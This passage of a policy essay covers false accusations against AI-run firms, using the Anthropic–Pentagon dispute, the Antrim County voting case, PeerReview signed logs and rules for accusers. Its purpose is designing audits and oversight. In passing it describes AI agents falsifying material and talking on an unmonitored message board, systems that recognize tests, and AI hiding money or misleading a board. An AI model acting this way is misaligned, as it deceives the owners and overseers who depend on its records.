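Michael's claim that Anthropic could interfere with a model during an operation meets the falsity test, since the government no longer defends it. The Pentagon also stood to gain from the accusation, which put pressure on Anthropic during a negotiation and served as a warning to other suppliers not to resist.

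It is uncertain whether Michael knew the claim was false. He may have assumed that Claude works like ordinary online software, which its maker can change or switch off at any time. But he was emailing Amodei that week and could have asked him, or asked the Pentagon's own engineers, who tested each version. Choosing not to check would meet the knowledge test, though an official in a hurry might not have thought to.

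The D.C. Circuit majority upheld the designation for reasons that would apply to an honest supplier that openly restricts its product, so the ruling doesn't confirm the claim. Even if the Pentagon used the label "supply chain risk" lawfully, it can mislead people. A customer who hears that a court upheld the label for Anthropic may well conclude that somebody found a backdoor.

### Signs of pretext in other cases

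Overseers of AI-run firms could look for the signs that persuaded Lin, but sincere officials produce some of them too.

Haste can produce several signs of pretext at once. Officials in a hurry tend to write the analysis after making the accusation, skip the comparison of milder measures and let whoever knows the company best assess the risk. If one official accusation in five is pretextual, and this kind of haste is three times as common in pretextual accusations as in sincere ones, then haste, counted once, raises the probability of pretext from 20% to 43%. An overseer who mistook its three symptoms for independent signs would get 87%.

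The Pentagon's timeline makes it unclear why it had to act before hearing from Anthropic. It allowed up to six months to remove Claude and expected the company to keep supplying it in the meantime. The majority's view suggests that an army can't stop using a tool before it has a replacement. That justifies the six months but not the lack of a hearing, which might have taken a week.

The fact that an assessor is also a negotiator is weaker evidence of a manufactured accusation than it first appears. Someone who has bargained with a supplier for months may know best how it is likely to behave, which was the majority's concern. But the dual role is a good reason to have someone else check the assessment. A disinterested engineer would probably have caught Michael's mistake about access to the deployed model.

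Shifting reasons are also ambiguous, because honest officials drop a claim when they learn that it is wrong. The important question is whether they also reduce the penalty. The government's lawyers conceded in court that the Section 3252 designation would not stop contractors from using Claude for work outside the Pentagon, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. But Hegseth never withdrew the post that told contractors the opposite, and the government defended the designation even after giving up the claim about mid-operation interference. If the minister in the Larkmoor example admitted that the board was in control but kept the ban, the board's control was probably never the reason for it.

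Officials' failure to consider milder measures is informative only if one of those measures would have dealt with the danger they alleged. Refusing updates would protect the Pentagon fairly well against a poisoned update, but it would do nothing about a supplier whose restrictions already get in the way. Replacing the supplier might be the only remedy for that. An overseer should therefore compare the penalty with the specific danger officials allege, which is much more informative than a general complaint that they were too harsh.

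The government's continued dealings with Anthropic need the same comparison. Michael's email of March 4 makes sense if the danger was Anthropic's restrictions, because a new contract would have removed them, but it is very hard to explain if the danger was sabotage, since a saboteur would sign any contract. The government told Lin that it feared secret changes to Claude regardless of its contractual rights.

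Whether all suppliers share the alleged risk is probably the most useful test for AI-run firms, because they are all opaque. If the minister bars Larkmoor because nobody can reconstruct its pricing decisions, the minister should also bar Pellgate once Pellgate runs on AI. The majority could reply that Anthropic differed because it enforced restrictions that other suppliers had accepted losing. An overseer should ask officials to name what is different about the accused, and then examine the evidence for that alone.

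Larkmoor would be easier to accuse than Anthropic was. Anthropic's best defence was that it could not interfere with Claude once the Pentagon had it, whereas Larkmoor's systems make new decisions every hour on computers that Larkmoor controls. This would give a government better grounds for sincere worry, or a more believable pretext if it were being dishonest.

Trump and Hegseth were unusually open about their anger in their posts, and few officials will be so careless again. A government that had studied Lin's ruling would stay quiet on social media, date its risk analysis before the announcement and include a page on milder measures. It would find it harder to fake a willingness to hear the company's response before the penalty took effect.

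## Records and tests that can clear an accused organization

A hearing before the penalty helps Larkmoor only if its board can present convincing evidence. Clearing evidence is a record or test result that an innocent organization can use to refute an accusation to outsiders. The minutes approving the second account are clearing evidence against Pellgate's original charge, because that charge concerned one account.

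Pellgate can reply that the systems may be hiding money somewhere else. Pellgate needs only one suspicious sign, while Larkmoor has to account for everything it did. Suppose Larkmoor makes 50,000 payments a year and an auditor checks a random sample. She must check about 13,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of ten hidden payments, and 47,500 if only one is hidden. However large her sample, Pellgate can suggest that the wrongdoing is too rare for it to detect.

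Larkmoor therefore needs evidence it can use to answer a broad accusation without explaining every payment. Paper ballots provided such evidence for American voting machines in 2020, although many people still believe the accusation against the machines.

### The wrong results in Antrim County

After the 2020 presidential election, Donald Trump and his allies alleged that voting machines had secretly changed votes. Much of the suspicion fell on Dominion Voting Systems, which supplied Antrim County, Michigan. Early on November 4, the county published results that had Joe Biden leading Trump 7,769 to 4,509. Trump won the final count 9,748 to 5,960. The county restated its figures four times over the next three weeks to correct this and other errors, so people had good reason to ask what had gone wrong.

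Halderman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, gives the fullest answer in *The Antrim County 2020 Election Incident* (2022). In October 2020 the county corrected three ballot designs, and one correction added a blank line for a write-in candidate in the village of Central Lake. Dominion's software numbers the boxes on all the county's ballots in one sequence, going through the townships alphabetically, so the new line raised the number of every later box by one.

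Staff loaded the new numbering into the county's central computer but updated only two of the 18 scanners before election day. When an outdated scanner recorded a vote for Trump as box 970, the central computer read that as a vote for Biden. It left out most of the votes for Biden and counted votes for the Libertarian candidate, Jo Jorgensen, as votes for Trump.

Halderman checked this explanation by taking the final results and moving the candidates' votes along by one place in the affected precincts. This gave Biden 7,761 votes and Trump 4,504, a combined 13 votes away from the totals the county had first published. When he also allowed for rarer cases, such as people who voted for one party but another party's candidate, he reproduced the wrong totals exactly. A scheme to steal votes would be very unlikely to produce the same numbers by chance.

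### The report that alleged fraud by design

A state court let Allied Security Operations Group (ASOG), a company run by Russell Ramsland, examine the county's election data. ASOG concluded in a December 2020 report that Dominion had purposely designed its system with errors "to create systemic fraud". Trump cited the report repeatedly, and a draft executive order based on it would have directed the defence secretary to seize voting machines. Halderman examined the same data and answered the report point by point.

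| ASOG's claim | Halderman's answer |
|---|---|
| A scanner in Central Lake had an error rate of 68% | ASOG had divided the number of "error" lines in the log by the number of all lines. One ballot can produce dozens of lines, including harmless warnings |
| The scanner rejected 82% of ballots and sent them to staff, who could change the votes | The scanner had handed the paper back to the voter, as a vending machine does with a crumpled banknote |
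| Somebody had deleted the records of staff changing votes | The county had never bought or installed the feature that creates those records |
| The entry "There is no permission to {0}" showed an attempt to zero the results | Programmers use {0} to mark a place where the software should insert text |
| The computer's security log had no entries from before November 4 | This was true, but the log had a size limit and automatically dropped its oldest entries |

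The missing log entries are the most useful example for AI-run organizations. An innocent gap looked like a cover-up because the surviving entries happened to begin the day after the election. Larkmoor's systems would fill such a log much faster than a county election office does, so with a badly chosen size limit, the company could lose the evidence for its defence before anyone accused it.

Some of ASOG's criticisms were sound. The central computer had gone at least two years without security updates, and staff shared an account that let them alter almost anything, including the logs. Halderman found no evidence that anyone had exploited these weaknesses. He also found that the reported result of a Central Lake vote on a marijuana shop may have been wrong. The measure tied in the first count and passed by one vote in the second, which seems to have left out three ballots.

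Michigan's attorney general had hired Halderman, and the state had an interest in a reassuring answer. The rest of his findings are easier to believe because he reported these faults and because another expert could repeat his calculations.

ASOG's central accusation meets the falsity test, and Trump stood to gain from it. It is less clear whether Ramsland knew it was false. Mistaking a programmer's placeholder for an attempt to erase votes looks more like incompetence than fabrication. He had also reported turnout of 781.91% in one Michigan precinct. Bridge Michigan's *GOP investigation finds no Michigan vote fraud, deems many claims 'ludicrous'* (2021) describes that figure as wildly out of line with the certified results. Publishing it without checking the official figure could amount to not caring whether it was true.

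### What the paper ballots proved

People who distrusted the computers had little reason to trust an expert's reading of the computers' logs, but they could still count the ballots. On December 17, Michigan officials counted all of Antrim's presidential votes by hand. Biden lost one vote and Trump gained 12.

Georgia ran a much larger check. Its law required a risk-limiting audit, in which officials examine enough paper ballots to make it unlikely that a wrong result goes undetected. A close race needs a bigger sample, and Biden led by only 0.3%, so the counties counted all of the roughly five million ballots by hand. The Carter Center (2021), which observed the count, called it the largest hand tally of a race in US history.

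The hand count gave Biden 2,475,141 votes and Trump 2,462,857, according to VotingWorks' *Risk-Limiting Audit Report* (2020). The total number of votes differed from the machine count by 0.1053%, and the gap between the candidates changed by 0.0099%, or about 500 votes. No county's margin changed by more than 0.73%. The Georgia Secretary of State's *Historic First Statewide Audit of Paper Ballots Upholds Result of Presidential Race* (2020) acknowledged that the audit also caught mistakes, as some counties discovered they had failed to upload memory cards.

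Miscounts mostly cancel out unless they favour one candidate. Hand and machine counts normally differ by 1% to 1.5%, which is more than Biden's lead in Georgia, but the net change there was only about one twenty-fifth of the final margin. Baltz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Audits of the 2020 American election show an accurate vote count*, collected audits from 856 local governments in 27 states and found that the audits shifted the net presidential count by only about 0.007%.

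The hand counts worked so well because voters had created the evidence before anyone made an accusation, and because people could check the evidence without understanding the software. The counts proved that the machines had reported the right winner from the ballots in the boxes, but not that every ballot came from an eligible voter. That takes other checks, such as comparing names with citizenship records. An accuser who loses the argument about machines can therefore switch to claiming that ineligible people voted.

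### Whom the ballots persuaded

In 2022, about 70% of Republicans told pollsters that Biden was not the legitimate winner, according to *Most Republicans still falsely believe Trump's stolen election claims* (Greenberg, 2022). By then, a Republican-led inquiry in Michigan had also found no fraud. In an April 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 63% of Republicans, 21% of independents and 9% of Democrats believed that the election had been stolen (Reuters, 2026). Reuters says the Republican share has barely changed in recent years. YouGov (2026) found that about half of Republicans held this belief in June, but the two polls asked different questions, which could explain the gap.

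The evidence may have had some effect on people's reasons for their belief. *Communicating with Voters to Build Trust in the U.S. Election System* (Bergeron-Boutin, Clayton and colleagues, 2023) reports that the share of Republicans who said they had solid evidence for their belief fell from 54% to 33%, while the share who said they had only suspicion doubled from 15% to 30%. Many people seem to have kept the belief after they stopped claiming to have solid evidence for it. Greenberg reports that some Trump supporters even told researchers that hearing the election was fair made them more doubtful.

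Experimental results are slightly more encouraging. For *What Effect do Audits Have on Voter Confidence?* (2023), Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues surveyed 2,000 Americans about hypothetical elections. Some learned only who had won, while others also learned that an audit had confirmed the winner and changed the count by 0.02% or 1%. An audit that found a typical number of errors raised confidence slightly, if at all. Respondents cared more about who had run the audit and how officials announced the results. In a 2024 survey of more than 6,000 people, The Elections Group's *Visual Audit Summaries Boost Election Confidence* found that pictures summarizing an audit made people more confident in elections in the place where it was held. Carey et al. (2024) note that studies disagree about whether fact checks refuting particular fraud claims raise confidence in elections more generally.

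Larkmoor's audience is easier to convince. Its forty owners and the supermarket's buyers have money at stake, can ask to see the documents, and mostly don't care which haulier wins an argument. An AI-run tax office or benefits agency would be much closer to the position of the voting machines. If one party promised to abolish it, that party's supporters might believe it had drifted whatever an audit found.

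### What the defamation suits achieved

Dominion also sued for defamation. Fox News settled for $787.5 million in 2023, and Newsmax, a smaller conservative network, agreed in August 2025 to pay $67 million (Riccardi, 2025). A Delaware judge had already ruled that Newsmax defamed the company (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025).

These sums greatly increase the expected penalty for a broadcaster that repeats such a story, but they did less to correct the public record. Fox did not have to apologize or retract anything on air, according to Axios' *Newsmax to pay $67M settlement to Dominion Voting Systems* (2025), so a viewer who watched only Fox might never have heard that the story was false.

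Whether a defamation suit continues also depends on who owns the company. A business run by a former Republican election official bought Dominion in October 2025. The following June, the company dropped its $1.3 billion suit against Mike Lindell, a pillow manufacturer and Trump ally, and each side paid its own costs, according to ABC News' *Voting machine company drops $1B defamation suit against Mike Lindell* (2026). A jury had already ordered Lindell to pay $2.3 million for defaming a former Dominion director. The ballots in Georgia still add up to the same totals, though anyone who treats lawsuits as a guide to the truth might take the withdrawal as a sign that Lindell was right.

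### Logs that an innocent machine can rely on

A freight company's payments leave no equivalent of a box of ballots to recount unless someone designs one. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007) designed *PeerReview* as a substitute for networks of computers whose owners do not trust one another. It aims to expose any computer that breaks the rules and to ensure that nobody can prove a fault against one that follows them.

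Each computer has a private key, which it uses to sign messages, and a public key, which lets others check the signature. When Larkmoor's computer sends a payment order to the bank's, it signs the order, and the bank's computer returns a signed receipt. Neither organization can later deny the exchange or forge a message from the other.

Each computer also writes everything it sends and receives into a log. It gives each entry a fingerprint, a short number calculated from the entry and from the fingerprint before it. In the notation of Haeberlen and colleagues, the fingerprint of entry k is

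hₖ = H(hₖ₋₁ || sₖ || tₖ || H(cₖ))

where H is the function that calculates fingerprints (a hash function), sₖ is the entry's sequence number, tₖ its type and cₖ its content. The sign || means that the computer joins the items end to end. Because every fingerprint depends on the one before, a change to an early entry alters all the later ones. Engineers call this a hash chain.

#### A log with three entries

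A simplified example shows how the chain reveals an alteration. Each new fingerprint is calculated by multiplying the previous one by 31, adding the payment in dollars, and taking the remainder after dividing by 1,009. The starting value is 7. Larkmoor logs three payments, then somebody changes the second from $4,000 to $400.

| Entry | Original amount | Original fingerprint | Altered amount | New fingerprint |
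|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fuel supplier | $1,200 | 408 | $1,200 | 408 |
| 2. Reserve account | $4,000 | 504 | $400 | 940 |
| 3. Tyre repairs | $900 | 380 | $900 | 779 |

Larkmoor's computer had signed the number 380 and sent it to the tyre company with the third payment. When an auditor asks for the log, the altered entries lead to 779, but the tyre company can produce the signed 380. The auditor therefore knows that somebody at Larkmoor changed the log, even though the tyre company never saw the second payment.

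The toy formula is easy to cheat because a payment of $5,009 gives the same fingerprint as one of $4,000. A good hash function makes such a substitute practically impossible to find. *PeerReview*'s original software used SHA-1, which researchers have since broken for this purpose, so a new system would need a stronger function.

#### Witnesses who repeat the work

An accurate log can still record bad behaviour, so *PeerReview* assigns each computer a few others as witnesses. They collect the fingerprints that the computer has signed and request the log entries in between. If the computer has kept one log for its owners and another for its bank, the two sets of fingerprints will not fit into a single chain. The witnesses then run a copy of the approved software on the logged inputs and compare the outputs with those in the log. A difference proves a fault, and anyone else can repeat the comparison.

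If a computer doesn't answer a witness, the other computers treat it as "suspected" rather than "exposed", because its connection may just be slow. It can clear itself at any time by answering. An overseer could treat Larkmoor's refusal to admit an outside inspector the same way, as a reason to keep asking but not as proof of anything about the payments.

Haeberlen and colleagues prove that no correct computer can expose another correct one as faulty. A false accuser would need either a message that the innocent computer never sent but that carries its signature, which requires forging the signature, or a replay that differs from what the approved software does, which fails when somebody else repeats it. The protection holds even if all the witnesses are dishonest, although they could then hide real faults. If one in ten of 1,000 participants is dishonest, giving each participant six random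 witnesses keeps the chance that anyone has only dishonest witnesses to about 0.1%.

Pellgate could therefore serve as a witness for Larkmoor without being able to frame it. However, Pellgate could also read Larkmoor's log, which is a serious drawback.

The checking also takes a lot of computing. When each file server had two witnesses, the servers handled about a third of their usual traffic, because every server also had to repeat the work of two others. If two witnesses reran Larkmoor's AI, the total computing bill would roughly triple, which Mona's café in Stockholm could not afford.

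### Where the guarantee fails for AI-run organizations

*PeerReview* requires software that always produces the same output from the same inputs, which AI systems often don't do. A language model usually picks each word partly at random, and even without that, tiny rounding differences can change its answer when the computer is busy with other work. Engineers can log the random numbers and control the rounding, though this slows the system. Otherwise a witness can only run the system many times and see how common the logged action is. If the approved system would make a certain odd transfer once in 200 runs, the transfer in the log could be due to chance or tampering. Because this evidence falls short of proof, an innocent firm can lose.

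Logs also miss activity outside the systems they cover. Haeberlen and colleagues acknowledge that two dishonest computers can exchange messages that no honest one ever sees. OpenAI's agents did something like this with their improvised message board. A log can also accurately record a false input. For example, Larkmoor's purchasing system could log an invented fuel price and then act on it correctly.

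The most serious limit is that replaying a program doesn't test its aims. *PeerReview* checks whether a computer followed its program, which Haeberlen and colleagues distinguish from whether it respected the program's purpose. If a storage network lets members choose how much space to contribute, a member who contributes nothing breaks no rule. Likewise, Larkmoor's approved software might have pursued growth at the owners' expense from the start, and every replay would still match. A witness can't use replay to check whether the software obeyed the board's instruction to run an honest and profitable haulage business, because that instruction isn't a program.

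An AI system's written reasoning may help an auditor judge its aims, but it is weaker evidence than a bank receipt. OpenAI's agents falsified some material, but METR's investigators did not see them alter the master record. Organizations therefore have good reason to keep their logs where their own AI cannot overwrite them.

### Testing the systems again

Independent re-testing can be done without old records. An engineer restores a copy of Larkmoor's systems, gives it invented invoices and opportunities to hide money from the board, and counts how often the copy hides money. She runs the same tests on another haulier's systems for comparison. The hand count in Georgia was also a re-test, because officials repeated the count and compared the results.

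Re-testing an AI system proves less than recounting ballots because the system, unlike a ballot, may give a different result the next time. If Larkmoor's systems pass all 300 tests, the engineer can be 95% confident that they fail less than 1% of the time in similar situations. At 5,000 decisions a day, that could still mean almost 50 failures a day. A system that recognizes a test may also behave better than usual. Passing in June does not show what the systems did in March, when the money moved, unless the tests were run on a copy kept from March.

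### Letting one inspector see the secrets

In a confidential inspection, an independent expert promises secrecy, reads records that the company will not publish, and reports only the answers to agreed questions. Larkmoor could let an inspector read its pricing software without giving Pellgate a way to underbid it. OpenAI made a similar agreement with METR over its agents' transcripts.

Outsiders then have to trust the inspector. Ramsland and Halderman reached opposite conclusions from the same data in Antrim, and if that data and the ballots had been secret, the public could only have chosen which expert to believe. The findings of Jaffe and colleagues suggest that many would have chosen based on who had appointed each expert. An inspector whom Larkmoor picks and pays will not convince the supermarket, and one whom Pellgate picks might publish whatever looks worst. Larkmoor and Pellgate could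 agree on an inspector, or the supermarket could choose one.

Hash chains can make an inspection easier to check later. The inspector publishes the fingerprint of the files she read, which reveals nothing about their contents. If somebody doubts her conclusion, a second inspector can confirm that Larkmoor has given him the same files. *PeerReview* also supports organizing records so that a company can disclose one part and prove that it belongs to a larger set the company has already signed. Larkmoor could show its customers the entries for the second account while keeping its prices secret.

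| Method | Accusation it answers best | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Signed logs and replay | The systems made this payment, or changed the record of it | Unlogged messages, false inputs and bad aims |
| Independent re-testing | The systems would hide money if they had the chance | Rare failures, past behaviour and systems that recognize tests |
| Confidential inspection | The secret software contains something harmful | Whatever the inspector overlooks or conceals |

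### Clearing Larkmoor

Larkmoor should start with the evidence that is easiest to produce. If the board's secretary sent the fingerprint of the minutes to the company's auditor on the evening the board approved the fuel reserve, the board can publish the minutes when Pellgate makes its accusation, and the auditor can confirm that the fingerprint matches. The match shows that the directors didn't write the minutes in response to the accusation. The bank can then confirm that the $4 million arrived and went only to fuel suppliers. With that preparation, the process might take a morning.

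How much this proves depends on how many innocent firms keep such records. Suppose an overseer has seen the odd transfers and puts the probability of drift at 50%. Suppose also that 80% of innocent firms and 2% of drifted ones could produce dated minutes. Producing them lowers the probability to about 2%, and failing to produce them raises it to 83%. If only 30% of innocent firms kept such minutes, failing to produce them would raise it only to 58%. A rule that every AI-run firm must keep dated approvals would therefore protect innocent firms and make a missing approval much more suspicious. That suspicion would be unfair to a firm that nobody had told to keep such records.

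If Pellgate now says there must be other hidden accounts, Larkmoor can ask its banks to list every account in its name and compare the payments with signed receipts from suppliers. This covers all 50,000 payments without anyone having to explain each one, though it would miss an account at a bank nobody thought to ask. Re-testing addresses the claim that the systems would hide money if they could. The inspector reads the pricing software last because it is the slowest check and puts the most valuable secrets at risk.

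If Larkmoor's systems had opened the account on their own, the same checks would have exposed them. The auditor would have had no fingerprint of any approval, and the log would have shown the systems opening the account without an instruction from the board.

A third possibility is that Larkmoor's AI, which prepares the papers for board meetings, described the account as a fuel reserve while intending to use it for something else. This would be harder to detect because the minutes would be genuine and the log and receipts would match them. The inspector would have to read what the AI sent the five directors before the vote and ask each of them what they thought they were approving.

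## Rules for accusers and investigators

Larkmoor's board can refute Pellgate's charge in a morning, but only if somebody asks for its minutes before punishing the company. If Pellgate faces no consequences for lying, it can make up another charge next month. Rules can help with both problems, but nearly all of them also burden honest accusers, so a rule is worth having only if it burdens liars much more.

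### How large a penalty would have to be

Suppose a competitor would gain $40 million if an AI-run firm lost a national contract. A false accusation has a 25% chance of being acted on, costs $0.5 million to make and has a 20% chance of exposure. Its expected gain is $10 million, so under the payoff condition given earlier, lying stops paying only if

0.2 × F > $10 million − $0.5 million

which means that the penalty F must exceed $47.5 million. Few regulators could impose that much, and many accusers could not pay it. If the competitor has to disclose what it stands to gain, and this cuts the chance of action to 5%, a penalty above $7.5 million is enough. Better records help too, because they raise the chance of exposure.

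| Chance that somebody acts | Penalty needed if exposure is 20% likely | Penalty needed if exposure is 60% likely |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | $47.5 million | $15.8 million |
| 5% | $7.5 million | $2.5 million |

These figures are assumptions, and the last column is optimistic if the penalty applies only to accusers who knew their claims were false. If officials expose 60% of false accusations but can prove that the accuser knew in only a quarter of those cases, the chance of a penalty is 15%, and the penalty must exceed $10 million even with disclosure.

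Suppose a small supplier truthfully reports that the firm's systems cheated her out of $60,000. If officials have a 1% chance of wrongly deciding she lied, a $7.5 million penalty has an expected cost to her of $75,000. That is more than she lost, so she would be wise to keep quiet. A penalty tied to what the accuser stood to gain avoids this. With a gain of $60,000 and the original chances, a $75,000 penalty is enough to deter a lie, and the same 1% risk of error has an expected cost to her of only $750.

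### The Athenian fine

Ancient Athens penalized accusers based on the vote, which avoided having to prove what they knew. A citizen who brought a public prosecution and won less than a fifth of the judges' votes owed a fine of 1,000 drachmas and lost the right to bring public cases, according to *The Penalty for Frivolous Prosecutions in Athenian Law* (Harris, 1999). At least 501 judges heard such a case, so the prosecutor needed at least 101 votes. The city paid judges half a drachma a day, so the fine equaled 2,000 days of a judge's pay. The politician Aeschines lost badly enough in 330 BC to end his career as a prosecutor.

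Harris contrasts this with England in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, where the victim of a malicious prosecution had to sue and prove that the accuser had no reasonable cause. Records of more than 3,000 civil cases, from four sample years between 1740 and 1815, contain no identified suit of this kind. Malicious prosecutions were presumably more common than such suits. The modern test for sham litigation poses a similar obstacle.

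The Athenian rule, which penalized accusers who won less than a fifth of the votes, would treat honest accusers of AI-run firms badly. An analyst who saw odd payments and couldn't obtain the board minutes might accuse a firm in good faith, then lose every vote once the board produced them. A competitor with a convincing forgery could win well over a fifth. The penalty depends on how weak the case looks by the time of the vote, and that depends a good deal on what the accused was able to keep private beforehand.

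On Harris's reading, an Athenian prosecutor could formally withdraw a charge at a preliminary hearing without penalty, but could not simply fail to turn up. Historians dispute the details, and Wallace argues that most prosecutors who abandoned a case kept their right to bring others. Withdrawal without penalty would suit the honest analyst, who could drop her complaint as soon as she saw the minutes. In Athens, it also let accusers take money for dropping charges. According to an opponent, a prosecutor named Theocrines took 200 drachmas to drop a charge of mistreating an orphan. An overseer who allows withdrawal without penalty should therefore require both sides to report any payment for it.

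The Athenians also exempted some accusations from fines. The speechwriter Isaeus, in *On The Estate Of Pyrrhus* (1927 translation), says that denunciations to a magistrate called the archon carried no fine, even if the accuser won no votes.

A standard objection to fines is that they frighten the poor more than the rich, and Athens has an example of this too. Andocides claimed that his enemy Callias had paid a man named Cephisius 1,000 drachmas to prosecute him. The payment happened to equal the fine, so Cephisius could have lost disastrously without losing any money. He would also have lost the right to prosecute, which Callias could not have bought back for him, and this is an argument for non-monetary penalties. But a rich accuser can hire somebody new each time, so any penalty, whether a fine or a ban, should extend to whoever paid for the accusation.

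### Deposits

An overseer can collect a deposit from the accuser before it opens a case and keep the money if the complaint fails. It then doesn't have to collect a fine from a front company. Athenian courts used a mild version of this in private suits. In disputes over more than 1,000 drachmas, each side paid 30, and the loser reimbursed the winner.

A flat deposit screens out the wrong people. A competitor who expects to gain $2 million would hardly notice a $50,000 deposit, while a driver who had seen Larkmoor's systems hiding payments might not have the money, so filing a complaint should be free. A deposit makes more sense when an accuser who stands to gain asks the office to restrict the accused before anyone has investigated, much as courts often require security from a party that wants an injunction.

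In the earlier permit example, Pellgate had a 60% chance of delaying Larkmoor's permit and an expected gain of $600,000. Suppose Pellgate had to deposit $1 million to ask for the delay, and Larkmoor received the money if the office granted the delay and later cleared Larkmoor. Pellgate's expected loss on the deposit would also be $600,000, and it would still have to pay its lawyers. An honest accuser who couldn't afford the deposit would lose only the right to demand a restriction, since the office could still impose one on its own.

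### Disclosing who gains

Accusers should disclose on the complaint form any contracts they are competing for, bets on the accused's shares, lawsuits between them and the accused, and anyone who paid for the complaint. They should also disclose political interests, such as a campaign against the agency's minister or a donation to such a campaign. An official who is negotiating with the accused has an interest too, even if they gain no money.

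Disclosure lets the overseer give a competitor's word the little weight it deserves, which is why it might so sharply reduce the chance that the overseer acts. If Pellgate lies about its interest, that lie is also easier to prove, because its bid for the supermarket contract is on file at the supermarket. Prosecutors similarly relied on Andrew Left's trading records in their case against him.

Officials may also discount what honest accusers say, even when it can be checked, as BaFin did with Wirecard's critics. Some people will stay silent if the accused could work out who they are. The office can withhold the accuser's name and tell Larkmoor only that the complaint came from a competitor for one of its contracts.

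### Rewards, and what penalties do to true reports

Some US agencies pay people for reporting wrongdoing, which gives people another motive to lie. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays 10% to 30% of the sanctions it collects in cases above $1 million, and requires people to submit tips under penalty of perjury. *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud* (Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo, 2017) models how large the reward should be relative to the penalty for lying.

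In their simplest version, an employee knows whether a firm has broken the law and can report it either way. She receives a reward R if the court convicts the firm, and pays a sanction f if it acquits. Let a be the chance that the court convicts an innocent firm and b the chance that it acquits a guilty one. She reports guilty firms and leaves innocent ones alone if

a/(1 − a) ≤ f/R < (1 − b)/b

Suppose a is 10%, b is 20% and the reward is $1 million. With any sanction from about $111,000 up to $4 million, she reports only guilty firms. Below that range she reports innocent firms as well, and above it she reports nobody. If both error rates are 45%, the range shrinks to between $818,000 and $1.22 million, and an official setting the sanction could easily miss it. Courts would probably make many mistakes in early cases about drift, since they have no settled way to recognize it.

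When honest accusers face retaliation, a smaller sanction is enough to deter them. With the first set of error rates, if reporting costs the employee $300,000 in lost work, she stops reporting guilty firms once the sanction reaches $2.5 million. Buccirossi and colleagues then add a separate trial to decide whether the accuser fabricated the charge. If that second court wrongly convicts an honest accuser 5% of the time, the sanction can rise to $50 million before she stops reporting, because she can easily lose the first case but is much less likely to lose both. An office should therefore never fine an accuser in the same decision that clears the accused.

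A fine also can't exceed what the accuser owns, so Buccirossi and colleagues favour criminal penalties for fabrication when rewards are large. They advise against making employees report to their employer first, because guilty managers could then buy their silence. The danger is more direct at Larkmoor, where the systems under suspicion might run the complaints inbox.

Their paper is a model, and nobody seems to have measured how many true reports a penalty suppresses. Economists writing in FREE Policy Briefs knew of only a few anecdotal cases of false reporting under the US reward programs. This suggests that perjury laws and the agencies' own screening work tolerably well there, but it doesn't show how many honest people those laws deter. There is better data on rewards. A study of large American companies that Buccirossi and colleagues cite found that employees uncovered 41% of frauds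 in industries where the False Claims Act pays rewards, and 14% elsewhere.

### Protecting people who turn out to be wrong

Whistleblower laws usually protect accusers who had good reason to believe a charge, even if it was false. The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive protects people who had reasonable grounds to believe their information was true when they reported it, whatever their motives, and requires member states to penalize those who knowingly report falsehoods. The AI Act extends the directive to reports of violations of the Act. California's SB 53 likewise protects covered employees of frontier developers who have "reasonable cause to believe" that they are disclosing a serious danger or a violation of the law.

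Someone who sincerely believes a charge on silly grounds may lose protection from retaliation, but they have not lied, and it seems right not to fine them. If the rule punished only accusers who know a charge is false, Pellgate's managers would go unpunished even if they had told their staff not to open Larkmoor's accounts. The rule should also cover accusers who deliberately avoid checking.

Both laws protect people with a working relationship to the accused, so they wouldn't protect Pellgate. It may not need protection, since Larkmoor can't dismiss it. A self-employed driver who works for Larkmoor is much more exposed to retaliation, because the scheduling system could stop offering her loads. If Pellgate's own AI drafts its complaints, a named human should have to read and sign each one, so that there is a person to whom a rule about belief can apply.

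### Notice before publication: SaferProducts.gov

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission has run a public database of accusations against companies since March 2011. At SaferProducts.gov, people report injuries, or risks of injury, from consumer products. Under *Publicly Available Consumer Product Safety Information Database* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2021), they must give their name and address and affirm that the report is true to the best of their knowledge. The Commission does not publish the name and passes it to the manufacturer only with the reporter's consent.

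The Commission tries to send the manufacturer a copy of the report within five business days. The manufacturer can comment, or present evidence that the report is materially inaccurate, meaning false or misleading enough to affect a reasonable buyer's decision. The Commission originally had to publish the report on the tenth business day after sending the copy, even if it had not yet decided on a claim of inaccuracy. An August 2011 law allowed five more days for disputed reports and for those without a model or serial number.

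*Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2011), by Congress's audit office, the GAO, examined the first four months. Of 5,464 reports, 2,084 contained everything needed for publication. Manufacturers made 223 claims of inaccuracy, and the Commission fully accepted 149 of them, about 7% of the complete reports. In 119 of the 149, the reporter had named the wrong manufacturer. Notifying the named manufacturer is an easy way to catch that kind of mistake, and the Commission settled most disputes within ten business days.

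The harder disputes resemble Larkmoor's. The manufacturer bears the burden of proof, and the Commission rejected 43 claims, 35 of them for lack of proof. One manufacturer told GAO that showing its product had not caused an injury could be slow and expensive, because it might have to get the product back from the customer and test it in a laboratory. An AI-run firm with poor records could have similar trouble proving within ten days that its systems had not done what an accuser alleged.

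Manufacturers wanted stricter requirements for people filing reports, such as a mandatory model or serial number. The Commission expected this to reduce the number of reports. GAO found that 28% of published reports had no such number, which gives some idea of how many might have been lost. Limiting reports to people with firsthand knowledge might have excluded the doctors and firefighters who see the worst injuries.

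GAO did not try to count malicious reports, so the figures are mostly evidence about honest error. The form has no question about whether the reporter competes with the manufacturer, and someone who only watched another person use a product can report as a consumer. A right of reply helps only firms that use it, and fewer than half of published reports carried a manufacturer's comment (Consumer Federation of America, 2016). Some firms may have replied but asked the Commission not to publish their comments.

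### Company Doe and the cost of secrecy

The first company to sue over the database fought the whole case in secret. A local government agency had submitted a report attributing an infant's death to the company's product. The company objected, and the Commission proposed several edited versions, but they could not agree. In 2011 the company sued under the name Company Doe. The appeals court later described these events in an opinion attached to the Media Freedom and Information Access Clinic's *Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2014).

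The trial judge took nine months to rule on the request for secrecy, and by then he had decided the whole case in secret. He found that the report was materially inaccurate and did not describe a harm related to the product's use, and he barred the Commission from publishing it. Three months later the court released his opinion with redactions the company had chosen, which blacked out nearly all the facts.

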